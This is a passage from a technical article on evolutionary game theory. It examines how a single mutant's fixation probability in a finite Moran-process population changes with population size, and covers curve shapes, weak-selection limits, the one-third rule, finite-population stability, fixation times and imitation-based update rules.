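| rises | falls | UDP | [20, 3, 1.9, 1.1] |
| falls | falls | DP or DUDP | [80, 6, 1, 1.5] and [8, 1.8, 2, 0.9] |

The curve could turn more times in between, but Pires and Broom found no cases where it does. Among the known shapes, the thresholds determine which one the curve has, except when it falls at both ends, where two shapes remain possible.

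### Rises between two falls

In the series [a, 2, 1.8, 1], the end of the curve becomes a fall at a = 5.2, but the first step doesn't become a rise until a = 10.6. Between these values the curve falls at both ends. The three DUDP games that Pires and Broom plotted in this range turn at these points:

| a | ρ_2 | Minimum | Maximum | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.526 | 0.491 at N = 4 | 0.504 near N = 22 | 0.5 |
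| 8 | 0.526 | 0.512 at N = 3 | 0.521 near N = 9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.524 at N = 3 | 0.536 at N = 8 | 0.5 |

As a increases, the initial fall shrinks, and the peak gets higher and occurs at a smaller population size. At a = 12, the initial fall is gone and the shape is UDP.

Pires and Broom describe DUDP as a transitional shape between DUP and UDP, but not every series of games passes through it. As a increases in the games [a, 3, 2, 1], the first step becomes a rise at a = 9 and the end of the curve becomes a fall at a = 12. Between these values, the curve rises at both ends, as in the UP example with a = 10. The intermediate shape depends on which threshold comes first.

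### Doves near the critical value

The shape DUD0 also occurs in anti-coordination games, but for a different reason. Pires and Broom found it in all five anti-coordination orderings that allow a zero limit, when I was positive but very close to zero. Their main example is a dove among hawks in the game [5.5, 5, 6, d], where d is what hawks earn from fighting each other:

| I | d (rounded) | Shape |
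|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.530 | DUP |
| 0.0001 | 4.531 | DUD0 |
| 0.0005 | 4.535 | DUD0 |
| 0.001 | 4.540 | DUD0 |
| 0.005 | 4.581 | D0 |
| 0.01 | 4.631 | D0 |

Adding the contributions of the first and last terms of the denominator, as at I = 0, gives for large N

1/ρ_N ≈ b/(b − d) + c/(c − a) × √(ac/(bd)) × e^((N−1)I)

While N is much smaller than 1/I, the exponential is close to 1 and the curve is almost the same as at I = 0. It falls to a minimum and then starts to rise, as if towards a positive limit of about 0.04. Once N is comparable to 1/I, the last terms grow quickly and the fixation probability collapses. Sample and Allen proved that the resident strategy's single-mutant fixation probability divided by the mutant strategy's stays between two constant multiples of e^(NI). A small I therefore has little effect on this ratio until N approaches 1/I.

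For d = 4.54, where 1/I is about 1,000, the dove's fixation probability is:

| N | ρ_N |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4545 |
| 10 | 0.1017 |
| 50 | 0.0344 |
| 120 | 0.0294 |
| 250 | 0.0305 |
| 500 | 0.0279 |
| 1,000 | 0.0201 |
| 2,000 | 0.0090 |

The dove's chance of taking over has a minimum near N = 120 and a peak near N = 250, then falls below 1% by N = 2,000. A scan that stopped at N = 200 would show only the fall and the rise, wrongly suggesting the code DUP, with a positive limit.

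The peak comes well before N = 1/I because the rise is so weak. In large populations, each extra resident reduces the denominator by an amount that shrinks like 1/N², so even slow growth in the last terms soon outweighs the reduction. As I approaches zero, the population size at the peak grows only like 1/√I, while the size at which the probability collapses grows like 1/I. At I = 0.0001, the peak is near N = 650 and the collapse is around N = 10,000. At I = 0.005 and above, the last terms start to grow before the initial fall has finished, so the curve never rises.

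These games are sensitive to rounding. The critical value of d is about 4.53036. At exactly 4.530, I is about −0.00004, so the true limit is 0.094 instead of 0.040, but the difference becomes clear only when N is in the tens of thousands. Reproducing the curve for I = 0 requires solving for d to many more decimal places.

### How far to scan

The same maximum N won't suit every game. A scan up to N = 100 covers every turn in the stag hunter's curve but stops before the minimum of the dove's curve at d = 4.54. A practical rule is to estimate the population size at which the large-population formulas become accurate, scan well past it, and check the result against the known end of the curve:

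1. Find how the curve must end. If the limit is zero, it ends by falling. If the limit is positive, use the sign of Δ.
2. Estimate a characteristic population size. For a coordination game this is 1/H, where H is the exponential rate of decline. For any other game, take the largest of 1/|I|, 1/|ln(b/d)| and 1/|ln(a/c)|.
3. Compute ρ_N at every size up to ten times this value, and at least up to N = 100.
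4. Compare the last direction in the scan with the direction from step 1. If they differ, keep going until the missing turn appears.

The formula of Souza and colleagues gives H = 0.0086 for the stag hunter, so the characteristic size is about 116 and the scan should run to about N = 1,200. That is far beyond the peak at N = 15, but a scan of that length leaves little doubt that the final decline has begun. For the dove with d = 4.54, the same rule means scanning to about N = 10,000.

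Step 2 uses two logarithms because convergence is slow near the boundaries between classes of game, where b is close to d or a is close to c. Antal and Scheuring saw this in the average time to fixation for the games [a, 4, 3, 1]. When a is below 3, these are anti-coordination games, and their fixation times eventually grow exponentially with N. The closer a was to 3, the larger the population had to be before this growth appeared.

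A complete scan up to N = 10,000 takes about 50 million steps, which is manageable. For much larger populations, a faster method is to compute every size up to about 1,000 and then compare ρ_N with ρ_{N+1} at sizes roughly 5% apart. Each comparison shows whether the curve is rising or falling, and if the direction changes between two sampled sizes, the sizes between them can be checked more closely. This works because turns in very large populations tend to be far apart, whereas the rise at c = 35 in the Stag Hunt lasts for only about six population sizes.

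The rule is a heuristic, and the factor of ten is a judgement based on the examples here. It is least reliable when Δ is close to zero. For example, the curve for [5.21, 2, 1.8, 1] peaks at around N = 1,500, but all three quantities in step 2 are below 2, so step 3 stops at N = 100. Only step 4 extends the scan to the peak.

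## Setting the strength of selection

Most of the curves so far use w = 1. Much of the theory of games in finite populations assumes weak selection, meaning that w is close to zero and the game barely affects reproduction. Pires and Broom suggest that this assumption may have kept researchers from noticing the rising curves, and a simple argument supports them. As w approaches zero at any fixed N, ρ_N approaches the neutral value 1/N, and ρ_{N+1} approaches the smaller value 1/(N + 1). So every curve falls between N and N + 1 once w is small enough. But how small w has to be depends on N, and for a game like the dove's, the curve still rises at some larger population size for any positive w.

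### The first-order formula

Weak selection is convenient because it turns the products in the denominator of ρ_N into sums. Let δ_k be a mutant's average payoff minus a resident's when there are k mutants. For small w, the fitness ratio γ_k is about 1 − wδ_k, and the product of the first j ratios is about 1 − w(δ_1 + … + δ_j). Each δ_k appears in N − k of these products, so the denominator is roughly N − w Σ (N − k)δ_k. Its reciprocal, again to first order in w, is

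ρ_N ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) Σ (N − k)δ_k, with k running from 1 to N − 1

Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, use this form for games with many players. With the payoffs of a two-player game, the sum works out to

ρ_N ≈ 1/N + (w/6N)[N(a + 2b − c − 2d) − (2a + b + c − 4d)]

Separating the part that depends on N shows why this formula cannot produce a rise when w is small:

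ρ_N ≈ w(a + 2b − c − 2d)/6 + [1 − w(2a + b + c − 4d)/6]/N

The first part is constant. The second shrinks as N grows if w(2a + b + c − 4d) is less than 6, which holds for any game when w is small enough.

For the dove among hawks, [5.5, 5, 6, 3], the formula becomes 0.583w + (1 − 1.67w)/N, which falls as N grows for every w below 0.6. At w = 0.01 it falls towards 0.0058. The exact curve stops falling at about N = 241 and then rises towards 0.0192, more than three times as high. The formula is inaccurate here because it replaces a product of up to N − 1 ratios with 1 minus a sum. Each term of that sum is small, but the number of terms grows with N, so this is accurate only when Nw, and not just w, is small.

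### The one-third rule

In a large population, the first-order formula puts ρ_N above the neutral benchmark 1/N when

a + 2b > c + 2d

Dividing by 3 turns this into a comparison of payoffs in a population that is one-third mutants. Selection favours a single mutant if mutants would earn more than residents in that mixture. In a coordination game, this means the threshold fraction x* must be below one-third. Nowak and colleagues derived this one-third rule in 2004, and according to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), it also holds for a wide range of other processes.

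The fraction one-third comes from the weights N − k, which give payoff differences more influence when mutants are few. The average number of mutants, k, under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014) reach the same fraction in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* by treating the number of mutants as a random walk. When selection is very weak, the time the walk spends at each k is nearly proportional to N − k, so mutants make up about a third of the population on average.

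The same inequality applies to anti-coordination games, where it requires mutants to make up more than one-third of the stable mixture. Traulsen and Hauert put this threshold at two-thirds, but that does not follow from their formula. In the game [1, 2, 2, 1], mutants make up only half of the stable mixture, but a + 2b = 5 exceeds c + 2d = 4, so weak selection still favours a single mutant.

Because the rule only compares the fixation probability ρ_N with 1/N, a mutant can satisfy it at every population size even though ρ_N keeps falling as N grows.

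### Two orders of limits

Results for weak selection in large populations involve two limits, w → 0 and N → ∞, and the answer can depend on which comes first. Jeong and colleagues named the two orders, and Sample and Allen gave them formal definitions:

- In the wN limit, weak selection comes first. A statement is true in this limit if, for every sufficiently large N, it holds for all sufficiently small w. How small w must be may depend on N.
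- In the Nw limit, the large population comes first. A statement is true in this limit if, for every sufficiently small w, it holds for all sufficiently large N. How large N must be may depend on w.

The statement "one more hawk lowers the dove's chance of taking over" is true in the wN limit, because for any given N, a small enough w makes the curve fall at that point. It is false in the Nw limit, because for any given w, the curve rises once N is large enough.

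Constant fitness is the simplest case for comparing the resulting formulas. Suppose that a mutant has fitness 1 + s and a resident has fitness 1, with s small and positive. In the wN limit, Sample and Allen obtain ρ_N ≈ 1/N + s/2. In the Nw limit, they obtain ρ_N ≈ s. With s = 0.01:

| N | Exact ρ_N | 1/N + s/2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1045 | 0.1050 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0157 | 0.0150 | 0.0100 |
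| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0060 | 0.0100 |

Each formula is accurate at one end of the table and badly wrong at the other. The change happens around N = 100, where Ns = 1. In this example, both orders agree that the mutant does better than a neutral one whenever s is positive. In games they can disagree:

| | wN limit | Nw limit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_N | 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d) | (b − d)w if b > d and a + b > c + d |
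| ρ_N is above 1/N | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b ≥ c + d |
| the mutant strategy fixates more easily than the resident strategy | a + b > c + d | a + b > c + d |

The table leaves out some ties. If b > d and a + b = c + d, the fixation probability in the Nw limit is (b − d)w/2. If b ≤ d or a + b < c + d, it is zero to first order in w. The sum a + b appears because the integral I, which determines the limit in anti-coordination games at fixed w, is close to w(c + d − a − b)/2 when w is small.

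Adding b > d to a + b ≥ c + d gives a + 2b > c + 2d, so any mutant that passes the second test in the Nw limit also passes it in the wN limit. The reverse is not true. In the game [50, 1, 18, 2], the stag hunter easily passes in the wN limit, since 52 > 22, but fails in the Nw limit because b < d.

### Where the dove's minimum goes

Pires and Broom computed the dove's curve for several selection strengths. As w decreased, the minimum moved to larger populations, at a size roughly proportional to 1/w. They found this numerically, but a short calculation explains it.

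1. For small w and large N, ln γ_k is about −w[(b − d) + (a − b − c + d)k/N]. The expression in square brackets is the mutants' payoff advantage when they make up a fraction k/N of the population.
2. Adding these logarithms up to a mutant fraction y gives −Nw E(y), where E(y) = (b − d)y + (a − b − c + d)y²/2. The product of the ratios up to that point is therefore about e^(−Nw E(y)).
3. The denominator of ρ_N adds up N such products, so it is about N times the integral of e^(−Nw E(y)) over y from 0 to 1.

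Write σ for Nw, the selection strength scaled by population size. Taking the reciprocal and dividing by w gives

ρ_N / w ≈ 1 / (σ ∫ e^(−σE(y)) dy), with y running from 0 to 1

The right-hand side depends on N and w only through their product σ. Changing w therefore stretches the curve along both axes without changing its shape. Any minimum lies at a fixed value of σ, so halving w doubles the population size at which it occurs. Chalub and Souza proved error bounds for integral approximations of this kind, covering the Moran process and many others.

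For the dove, b − d = 2 and a − b − c + d = −2.5, so E(y) = 2y − 1.25y². Evaluating the integral numerically puts the minimum at σ = 2.34:

| Nw | ρ_N / w | wN formula | Nw formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.60 | 10.58 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 2.34 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.59 | 2 |

The wN formula follows the curve's initial fall but then keeps falling, while the Nw formula gives only the level that the curve eventually reaches. Sample and Allen suppose that other ways of combining the limits will give results "between these extremes in some sense". The dove's values do lie between the two formulas at the minimum and beyond it, but neither formula has a minimum, so they give no reason to expect one. Chalub and Souza distinguish a quasi-neutral regime, where the scaled strength of selection tends to zero, a selection-driven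 regime, where it grows without bound, and a balanced regime between them. The dove's minimum belongs to the balanced regime.

The minimum is therefore near N = 2.34/w when w is small. Carrying the calculation to the next order in w adds a constant, giving N ≈ 2.34/w + 6.7. This works well even at w = 1, where it predicts 9.0 and the exact minimum is at N = 9. The values for the two weakest selection strengths below come from the same expansion, and the others are exact:

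| w | Minimum at N = | ρ_N at the minimum | Large-population limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.234 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.0949 | 0.1429 |
| 0.01 | about 241 | 0.0134 | 0.0192 |
| 0.001 | about 2,350 | 0.00140 | 0.00199 |

Weak selection makes the rise smaller in absolute terms but does not eliminate it. At w = 1, the limit is 71% above the minimum, and when w is close to zero, it is still about 42% above. A study of this game with w = 0.01 and populations of up to 100 would show only a decline, even though the fixation probability rises by more than 40% from its minimum in larger populations.

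### Which rises survive

The large-population test for a final rise, b²(c − d) > d²(a − b), applies to the transformed payoffs 1 − w + wx. As w approaches zero, the transformed b and d both approach 1, so the squares drop out, and the common factor w cancels from the two differences. For a mutant with b > d and a + b > c + d, which gives it a positive limit, the condition for a final rise becomes

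b + c > a + d

Equivalently, a − b − c + d is negative, so the mutants' payoff advantage shrinks as they become more common. For the dove, b + c is 11 and a + d is 8.5.

Every anti-coordination game meets the condition, because b is larger than d and c is larger than a. This includes hawks whose curves only fall at w = 1, such as [1, 10, 2, 5]. Applying the full test to that game's transformed payoffs shows that weakening selection to any w below about 0.35 makes the curve end with a rise.

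The opposite can happen when the mutant plays a dominant strategy. In the UP example [10, 3, 2, 1], b + c is only 5 while a + d is 11. The curve ends by falling once w is below about 0.82, and when w is small it falls throughout. To see why, substitute u = σy in the integral, which turns the denominator of ρ_N / w into

∫ exp[−(b − d)u − (a − b − c + d)u²/(2σ)] du, with u running from 0 to σ

Increasing σ extends the range of integration. If a − b − c + d is positive, it also raises the integrand at every u, so the denominator grows and the fixation probability falls. If a − b − c + d is negative, the integrand shrinks as the range grows, and the two effects oppose each other. This is the continuous version of what happens in the dove's denominator, which gains a new term while its old terms shrink.

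The donation game lies on the boundary because b + c = a + d. When the mutant is a defector, its payoff advantage is the same at every mutant fraction, so under weak selection the game behaves like the constant-fitness case. This agrees with Theorem 1, which states that a defector's fixation probability always decreases as the population grows.

Stag hunters lose their rise too. Theorem 3 with the transformed payoffs shows that the rise from N = 2 to N = 3 disappears when w drops below about 0.47. For small w, no later rise replaces it. Integration by parts gives the rate at which the denominator changes with σ as

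½[∫ e^(−σE) dy + e^(−σE(1)) − σ(b − d) ∫ y e^(−σE) dy]

If b ≤ d, none of these terms is negative, so the denominator always grows. Under sufficiently weak selection, a curve can therefore rise only if b > d and b + c > a + d. No curve starts by rising, which rules out UP, UDP and UD0. DUDP is also ruled out, because its final fall requires a + d > b + c, which contradicts the condition for a rise. Of the eight shapes, only DP, D0, DUP and DUD0 remain.

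### Choosing between the approximations

A real population has a particular size N and strength of selection w, and neither is approaching a limit. It therefore makes sense to fix both values first and then check whether Nw is small or large. Jeong and colleagues describe 1/(Nw) as the approximate strength of random drift relative to selection. To test their formulas for the two limits, they took a population of 10,000 in which individuals could cooperate, defect or opt out of the game, and calculated the results at Nw = 0.01 and Nw = 100. The formulas for each limit correctly predicted when cooperators would outnumber defectors at the corresponding value of Nw.

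Whether w counts as small depends on the payoffs, since doubling every payoff difference has the same effect as doubling a small w. A better measure is Nw multiplied by the largest payoff difference between the two strategies. This is 2 for the dove, whose advantage is greatest when it is rare, and 32 for the stag hunter, whose advantage is greatest when it is common. At Nw = 1, the first-order formula is 9% too low for the dove. For the stag hunter, it gives 6 times the neutral value, while the integral formula gives 4.0 times.

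The two limits give different answers about whether selection favours a single stag hunter over a neutral mutant. According to the integral formula, the changeover occurs at Nw ≈ 235. With w = 0.001, a single stag hunter is therefore more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant in any population from a handful of individuals up to about 235,000. The wN limit is correct over that whole range, although Nw is far above 1 in most of it.

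If the scaled measure is well below 1, the first-order formula is accurate. If it is well above 1, the formulas for large populations at fixed w apply, with the transformed payoffs. In between, where the dove's minimum lies, neither approximation is reliable, but the exact recursion is fast enough that there is little reason to approximate.

Some models make w shrink as N grows. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) calls the rules that link w to N "scaling relations" and treats them as critical to defining the large-population limit. If w = 1/√N, for example, Nw grows without bound, but the dove's fixation probability is close to 2/√N in large populations and keeps falling. Adding a resident then also weakens selection, so each value of N gives a point on a different fixed-w curve. Measuring the effect of the extra resident alone requires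 keeping w fixed as N changes.

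## Judging what a rise means

When ρ_N rises, an extra resident makes a single mutant more likely to take over. Two other statements about the mutant sound similar but can be true or false independently of a rise:

- ρ_N exceeds 1/N. The mutant is then more likely to take over than a neutral mutant in a population of the same size.
- Selection favours A over B. This means that a lone A among B players is more likely to take over than a lone B among A players.

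The second comparison is between ρ_N, written here as ρ_A, and ρ_B, the fixation probability of a lone B. The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A equals γ_1γ_2…γ_{N−1}, the last term in the denominator of ρ_N. Selection therefore favours A over B when that product is below 1.

### A falling curve that crosses 1/N

Taylor and colleagues give the example [2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2], a coordination game with the same payoff ordering as the stag hunter's. The formula gives:

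| N | ρ_A | 1/N | ρ_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4500 | 0.5000 | 0.5500 |
| 3 | 0.3069 | 0.3333 | 0.3351 |
| 4 | 0.2347 | 0.2500 | 0.2304 |
| 7 | 0.1411 | 0.1429 | 0.1012 |
| 8 | 0.1253 | 0.1250 | 0.0810 |
| 20 | 0.0562 | 0.0500 | 0.0105 |
| 73 | 0.01377 | 0.01370 | 0.00001 |
| 74 | 0.01350 | 0.01351 | 0.00001 |

The mutant's fixation probability falls throughout, but it is above the neutral benchmark of 1/N from N = 8 to N = 73. Taylor and colleagues print this range as 10 to 76, but their formula gives 8 to 73. At N = 8, for example, it gives a fixation probability of 1/7.98, just above the neutral 1/8. Selection favours A over B from N = 4 upwards, including sizes at which neither strategy beats the benchmark.

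Between N = 10 and N = 20, the denominator of ρ_A grows by about 0.8 for each added resident, compared with 1 under neutral drift, so ρ_A falls more slowly than 1/N and ends up above it. By N = 73, each added resident increases the denominator by 1.4, and ρ_A is no longer above 1/N. For ρ_A to rise, the denominator would have to shrink, which is a much stronger condition than growing more slowly than under neutral drift.

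The fixation probability of the stag hunter [50, 1, 18, 2] rises from N = 2 to N = 15 but stays below 1/N until N = 11, although selection favours stag hunters over hare hunters from N = 6. When ρ_N rises with N, the mutant's position relative to a neutral one always improves, because the product Nρ_N also rises. But a mutant that starts far below 1/N can stay below it over many increases in N.

### Eight selection scenarios

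Taylor and colleagues classify games at a given population size by two tests for each strategy. The invasion test asks whether a lone mutant is fitter than the residents around it, and the replacement test asks whether its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Four yes-or-no answers allow 16 combinations, but only eight can occur:

| Passes the invasion test | Passes the replacement test |
|---|---|
| A only | A only |
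| B only | B only |
| both | A only, B only or both |
| neither | A only, B only or neither |

A single game can move through several scenarios as N changes. In the game [3.1, 1.02, 3, 1], A is dominant in an infinite population, but up to N = 21 only B can invade and only B beats the benchmark. From N = 22 to N = 101, neither strategy can invade. Within that range, at first only B beats the benchmark, then neither does, then only A does. From N = 102, only A can invade and only A beats the benchmark.

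In the anti-coordination game [1.9, 1.1, 2, 1], both strategies beat the benchmark of 1/N from about N = 30 to about N = 650, after which only A does. Taylor and colleagues state that in large populations, only A beats the benchmark in such a game exactly when ab > cd. This is a good approximation, but the exact test is the sign of the integral I. For the dove in [5.5, 5, 6, 4.54], ab (27.5) exceeds cd (27.24), yet I is positive and the dove's fixation probability tends to zero as N grows, dropping below 1/N at around N = 6,300.

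### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

The classical definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes an infinite population. Residents playing B are stable if they do better against B than a mutant does (d > b), or if they do equally well against B and better against the mutant (d = b and c > a). Nowak and colleagues proposed a definition for a population of size N, which they call ESS_N. It requires that B pass two tests against A:

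1. A lone A is less fit than the residents: b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2).
2. A lone A is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant: ρ_N < 1/N.

In the game [2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2], B is stable by the classical definition, and a lone A is less fit than the residents at every population size. But from N = 8 to N = 73, B fails the second test, so it is not an ESS_N. The mutants are at a disadvantage only while they are few, and in populations of this size they get past that stage by chance often enough for B to fail.

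The second test can also fail in very large populations if the payoffs are extreme enough. Nowak and colleagues take d > b, set c to zero and let a grow without bound. At any large N, a lone A then takes over with probability close to b/(b + d), which can be nearly one half. But for fixed payoffs with d > b, the probability tends to zero as the population grows.

The problem persists even for mutants that differ only slightly from the residents. Molina and Earn (2021) proved this in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, for a game in which groups of n players contribute to a shared benefit and each player chooses how much to give. For every finite N, they found benefit and cost functions for which selection opposes the invasion of arbitrarily similar mutants but favours their fixation.

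Their condition compares how sharply the benefit and cost functions curve. After a small adjustment for population size, the curvature of the cost must be greater than that of the benefit, but less than 1 + 2(n − 1)/N times as great, where n is the group size and N is the population size. This margin shrinks as the population grows but never reaches zero. For groups of ten, it is 18% at N = 100 and 1.8% at N = 1,000.

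### Spite in small populations

A strategy can also spread by harming others. In the game [1, 10, 2, 11], playing A instead of B lowers the player's payoff by 1 and the opponent's by 9, whichever strategy the opponent plays. B is therefore dominant in an infinite population. In a finite population, the harm is spread over the other N − 1 individuals, who each lose 9/(N − 1) on average. This exceeds the player's own loss of 1 when N is below 10.

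At N = 5, a lone A is 2.9 times as likely to take over as a lone B. The two are equally likely at N = 10, and at N = 20 a lone A is about one-ninth as likely. Taylor and colleagues proved that whenever b > c, selection favours A in sufficiently small populations, even if A is dominated. This explains why a mutant can be well above the benchmark in a small population and lose that advantage in a larger one.

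The game [3, 1, 3, 1] isolates the effect. Everyone earns 3 from an A player and 1 from a B player, so choosing B does not lower a player's own payoff from any given opponent and only withholds a benefit from others. The exact formula for games with a = c and b = d gives a fixation probability of 1/(2N) for a lone A and 3/(2N) for a lone B, so both probabilities fall as N grows while Nρ_N stays constant for each.

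A lone B is three times as likely to take over as a lone A at every population size. The fitness difference between A and B shrinks like 1/N, but the number of steps between one mutant and fixation grows with N, and the two effects cancel. Taylor and colleagues conclude that spite is irrelevant in large populations and that this game becomes equivalent to random drift, which is true of the fitness difference but not of the relative chances of fixation.

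### A reciprocator among defectors

Nowak and colleagues used the 1/N benchmark to study how cooperation might begin. Their mutant plays Tit-for-Tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the residents always defect. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Over ten rounds this gives the game [30, 9, 14, 10]. At w = 1 the results are:

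| N | ρ_N | N × ρ_N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.170 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 0.123 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 4.18 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 4.12 |

The reciprocator beats the benchmark from N = 4 to around N = 900. In very small populations, losing the first round to a defector matters too much because that defector is one of only a few competitors. In very large ones, selection acts against reciprocators for too long before they are common enough to benefit from one another.

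The fixation probability falls throughout the table, and playing more rounds does not make it rise at first. Theorem 3 requires a + b to exceed (n + 4)(n + 2) for an initial rise, but with n rounds a + b is 4n − 1, which is smaller for every n. More rounds do, however, make the benchmark easier to beat. To beat it under weak selection, the reciprocator needs more than 10.5 rounds on average at N = 3, more than 6.75 at N = 4 and more than 3 in a large population.

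### How long a takeover takes

A fixation probability doesn't measure how long fixation takes. Antal and Scheuring calculated the conditional fixation time, which is the average number of steps a single mutant needs to take over the population, counting only the runs in which it succeeds. A generation is N steps.

| Game | Conditional fixation time in large populations |
|---|---|
| Neutral drift | N(N − 1), exactly |
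| Dominance | proportional to N ln N |
| Coordination | proportional to N ln N |
| One tie (a = c or b = d, but not both) | proportional to N^(3/2) |
| Anti-coordination | grows exponentially |

A successful takeover takes the same average time whether it starts with a lone A among B players or a lone B among A players, even when their fixation probabilities are very different. Antal and Scheuring explain this by reversing the path of each successful takeover, which gives a takeover by the other strategy with the same number of steps. The reversed path's probability differs from the original's by a factor that is the same for every path, so it cancels from the average.

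When the mutant plays the dominant strategy, the time is approximately

[a/(a − c) + d/(b − d)] N ln N

For the UP example [10, 3, 2, 1] with N = 100, this gives about 800 steps, compared with 9,900 under neutral drift. Fixation is also fast in coordination games. Antal and Scheuring tested about 50,000 random games at each size up to N = 100 and found no coordination game slower than neutral drift. A reciprocator that fixes therefore does so quickly, although its fixation probability is tiny in a very large population.

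In an anti-coordination game, the pull towards the stable mixture delays fixation. If the mutant has a positive limit, the time grows roughly like √N e^(NJ), where J is the integral of ln γ(x) from the stable mixture to x = 1. With m as the payoff that both strategies earn in the mixture,

J = (c ln c − m ln m)/(c − d) − (a ln a − m ln m)/(a − b)

J determines whether a rise in ρ_N matters in practice. In the game [2, 20, 5, 1], ρ_N rises towards 0.95 and J is 0.055. Between N = 100 and N = 200, the fixation probability increases only from 0.948 to 0.949, while the conditional fixation time increases from roughly 300 generations to roughly 50,000, according to Antal and Scheuring's formula evaluated by the same large-population method. An observer of the larger population would almost always see a mixture of the two strategies.

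For the dove [5.5, 5, 6, 3], J is only 0.0089. Between N = 9 and N = 50, where most of the rise happens, the factor e^(NJ) increases from 1.08 to 1.56. Delay becomes serious only in much larger populations. At N = 1,000, a successful takeover lasts roughly 60,000 generations, compared with about 1,000 under neutral drift.

When a takeover is this slow, the chance that a mutant's lineage becomes established is often more useful than ρ_N. That chance is close to 1 − d/b in a large population, and for doves it equals the limit of ρ_N. A lone hawk in the same game also has an 8% chance of becoming established, even though its fixation probability tends to zero.

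Weak selection moves the dove's minimum to larger populations, in proportion to 1/w. Pires and Broom calculated the conditional fixation times at these minima and found that they grow only like N², as they do under neutral drift, because weak selection also weakens the pull towards the mixture. For small w, the dove's exponential factor is about e^(0.05Nw), and Nw stays near 2.34 at the minimum, so the factor stays near 1.12. Even at Nw = 10, where three-quarters of the rise after the minimum is complete, the factor is only 1.65.

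### Fixation probabilities as transition rates

Many models assume that new mutations are rare, so the population usually consists almost entirely of one strategy, which a mutant occasionally replaces. *Evolution of a theory of mind*, for example, computes the prevalence of up to 49 strategies this way, treating at most two as present at any time. Such models need only the fixation probability for each pair of strategies.

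Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, worked out the two-strategy case for the Moran process. If each newborn has the same small probability μ of switching strategy in either direction, the population moves from all B to all A with probability μρ_A per step, and back with probability μρ_B. In the long run, it spends this share of its time at all A:

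ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

The share depends only on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, so a rise in ρ_A does not guarantee a larger share. For the dove in the game [5.5, 5, 6, 4.54], ρ_A rises between N = 120 and N = 250, but the doves' share falls from 42.5% to 39.5% because the hawk's fixation probability rises by a larger proportion.

A strategy can also prevail in the long run without any rise in its fixation probability. Fudenberg and colleagues give the coordination game [16, 8, 1, 24] as an example. By Theorem 1, the fixation probabilities of both strategies fall with each increase in N and tend to zero. But ρ_B falls faster, and at N = 50 the population consists entirely of A players more than 99.9% of the time. This happens even though everyone would earn more if all played B, and B players earn more than A players in an even mixture.

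Population size affects the speed of change as well as the shares. A generation contains N births, so mutants that will eventually take over appear at a rate of Nμρ_N per generation. Under neutral drift this rate is μ at every population size. For the dove [5.5, 5, 6, 3], ρ_N grows by a factor of 1.6 between N = 9 and N = 50, but the rate grows by a factor of 8.7, mostly because a larger population produces more mutants. The rate can therefore increase with N even when ρ_N falls, as happens for the reciprocator up to at least N = 100.

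All of this requires one mutant's lineage to die out or take over before the next mutant appears. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) uses a common rule, that μN² must be much less than 1. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) derived more precise conditions by comparing the long-run distribution at a given mutation rate with its rare-mutation limit. For dominance and coordination games, a mutation rate μ well below 1/(N ln N) is enough. This is less strict than the common rule because most mutant lineages die out quickly. Including those that die out, neutral lineages last about N ln N steps on average.

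Wu and colleagues found that for anti-coordination games, the mutation rate must be exponentially small in N, with an exponent that depends on the payoffs and the strength of selection. At higher rates, new mutations keep arriving while the population is still near its stable mixture. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that their result for Hawk-Dove games depends on letting the mutation rate tend to zero first. At any fixed mutation rate, a sufficiently large population should spend most of its time near the mixture. Pires and Broom cite later models that deal with this by treating the mixture as an additional state.

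The requirement is much milder if selection weakens as the population grows. When N times the selection strength w stays constant, Wu and colleagues obtain the 1/(N ln N) condition for every class of game. The dove's minimum under weak selection is such a case, since Nw is always about 2.34 there. A model that uses fixation probabilities as transition rates can therefore be accurate around that minimum even if mutations are not exponentially rare, but at a fixed w it becomes unreliable for large enough populations.

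## Repeating the analysis for other update rules and population structures

The formula for ρ_N still applies under other update rules if the number of mutants fully describes the state of the population and changes by at most one per step. Only the ratios γ_k need to be recalculated, each as the chance of losing a mutant divided by the chance of gaining one under the new rule. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of cooperative antimicrobial resistance in a population of fluctuating volume* (2023) applies the formula this way to drug-resistant bacteria, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* applies it to games with more than two players.

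The backward loop for computing the curve and the explanation of why it rises apply unchanged to other update rules and population structures. Theorems 1 to 3, the limits and the test for a final rise need new derivations because they all use the Moran process's ratio of average payoffs.

### Imitation instead of birth and death

Models of social learning often use pairwise comparison. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* describes one step of it as follows. Chance picks a focal individual, then a model individual from among its neighbours. The focal individual adopts the model's strategy with probability

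1 / (1 + e^(−β(model's payoff − focal individual's payoff)))

The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, people copy others with probability 1/2, regardless of what anyone earns. At large β, they almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* uses β = 1, in line with earlier models and behavioural experiments.

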